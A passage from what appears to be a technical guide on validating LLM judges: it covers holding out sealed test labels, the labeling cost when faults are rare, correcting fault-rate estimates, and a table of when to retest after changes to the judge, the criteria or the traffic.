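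The remedy is to divide the labels into training, development and test sets. The team can put training examples in the prompt and compare versions of the judge on the development set. It does not look at the test set until it has finished changing the judge, then runs the judge on it once. If the judge fails and the team revises it, the team needs new labels for the next final test.

This remedy requires a lot of labeling when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 5%, a random test set with 50 faulty items requires about 1,000 labels, and so does every replacement. A team can label one large sample at the start and divide it into several sealed batches, as long as the traffic doesn't change before the team uses them.

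The same separation matters for correcting a fault rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the judge on data separate from the labels used for the correction. Otherwise the judge will appear to make fewer errors than it does on live traffic, and the correction will be too weak. Kim also criticises teams for validating judges on convenience samples, for rarely justifying the sample size, and for discarding the human ratings once the judge has passed. If the sample is random, the operator can keep using those ratings to correct the judge's estimates.

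### When to test again

A change in the judge, the criteria or the traffic calls for a new test, but not always for new labels.

| What changed | Are the old labels still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Yes, if the team did not use them for tuning | Run the new version on them and measure both error rates |
| The criteria | Only where the change would not alter the verdict | Relabel the affected items, then run the judge again |
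| The kinds of item in the traffic | They are still correct but no longer representative | Label a fresh random sample |
| Only the share of faulty items | Yes | Keep the error rates, but recalculate precision, workload and the limit for blocking |

A judge's agreement with people can fall when the mix of traffic changes, even if the judge itself does not. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research-integrity norms. Three people labelled about 1,000 responses to prompts framed in five ways. Agreement was lowest for covert prompts, both between the judges and people and among the people themselves. If such prompts became more common, a judge that had met an overall target could fall below it.

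SkillsMP recommends testing the judge again after any change to the model or prompt, or when the confidence intervals for live results widen unexpectedly. Regular checks on the anchor items described earlier can reveal changes that a vendor makes without notice. If the judge blocks actions, the operator should test a planned change before it goes live, because the new version's mistakes would take effect immediately.
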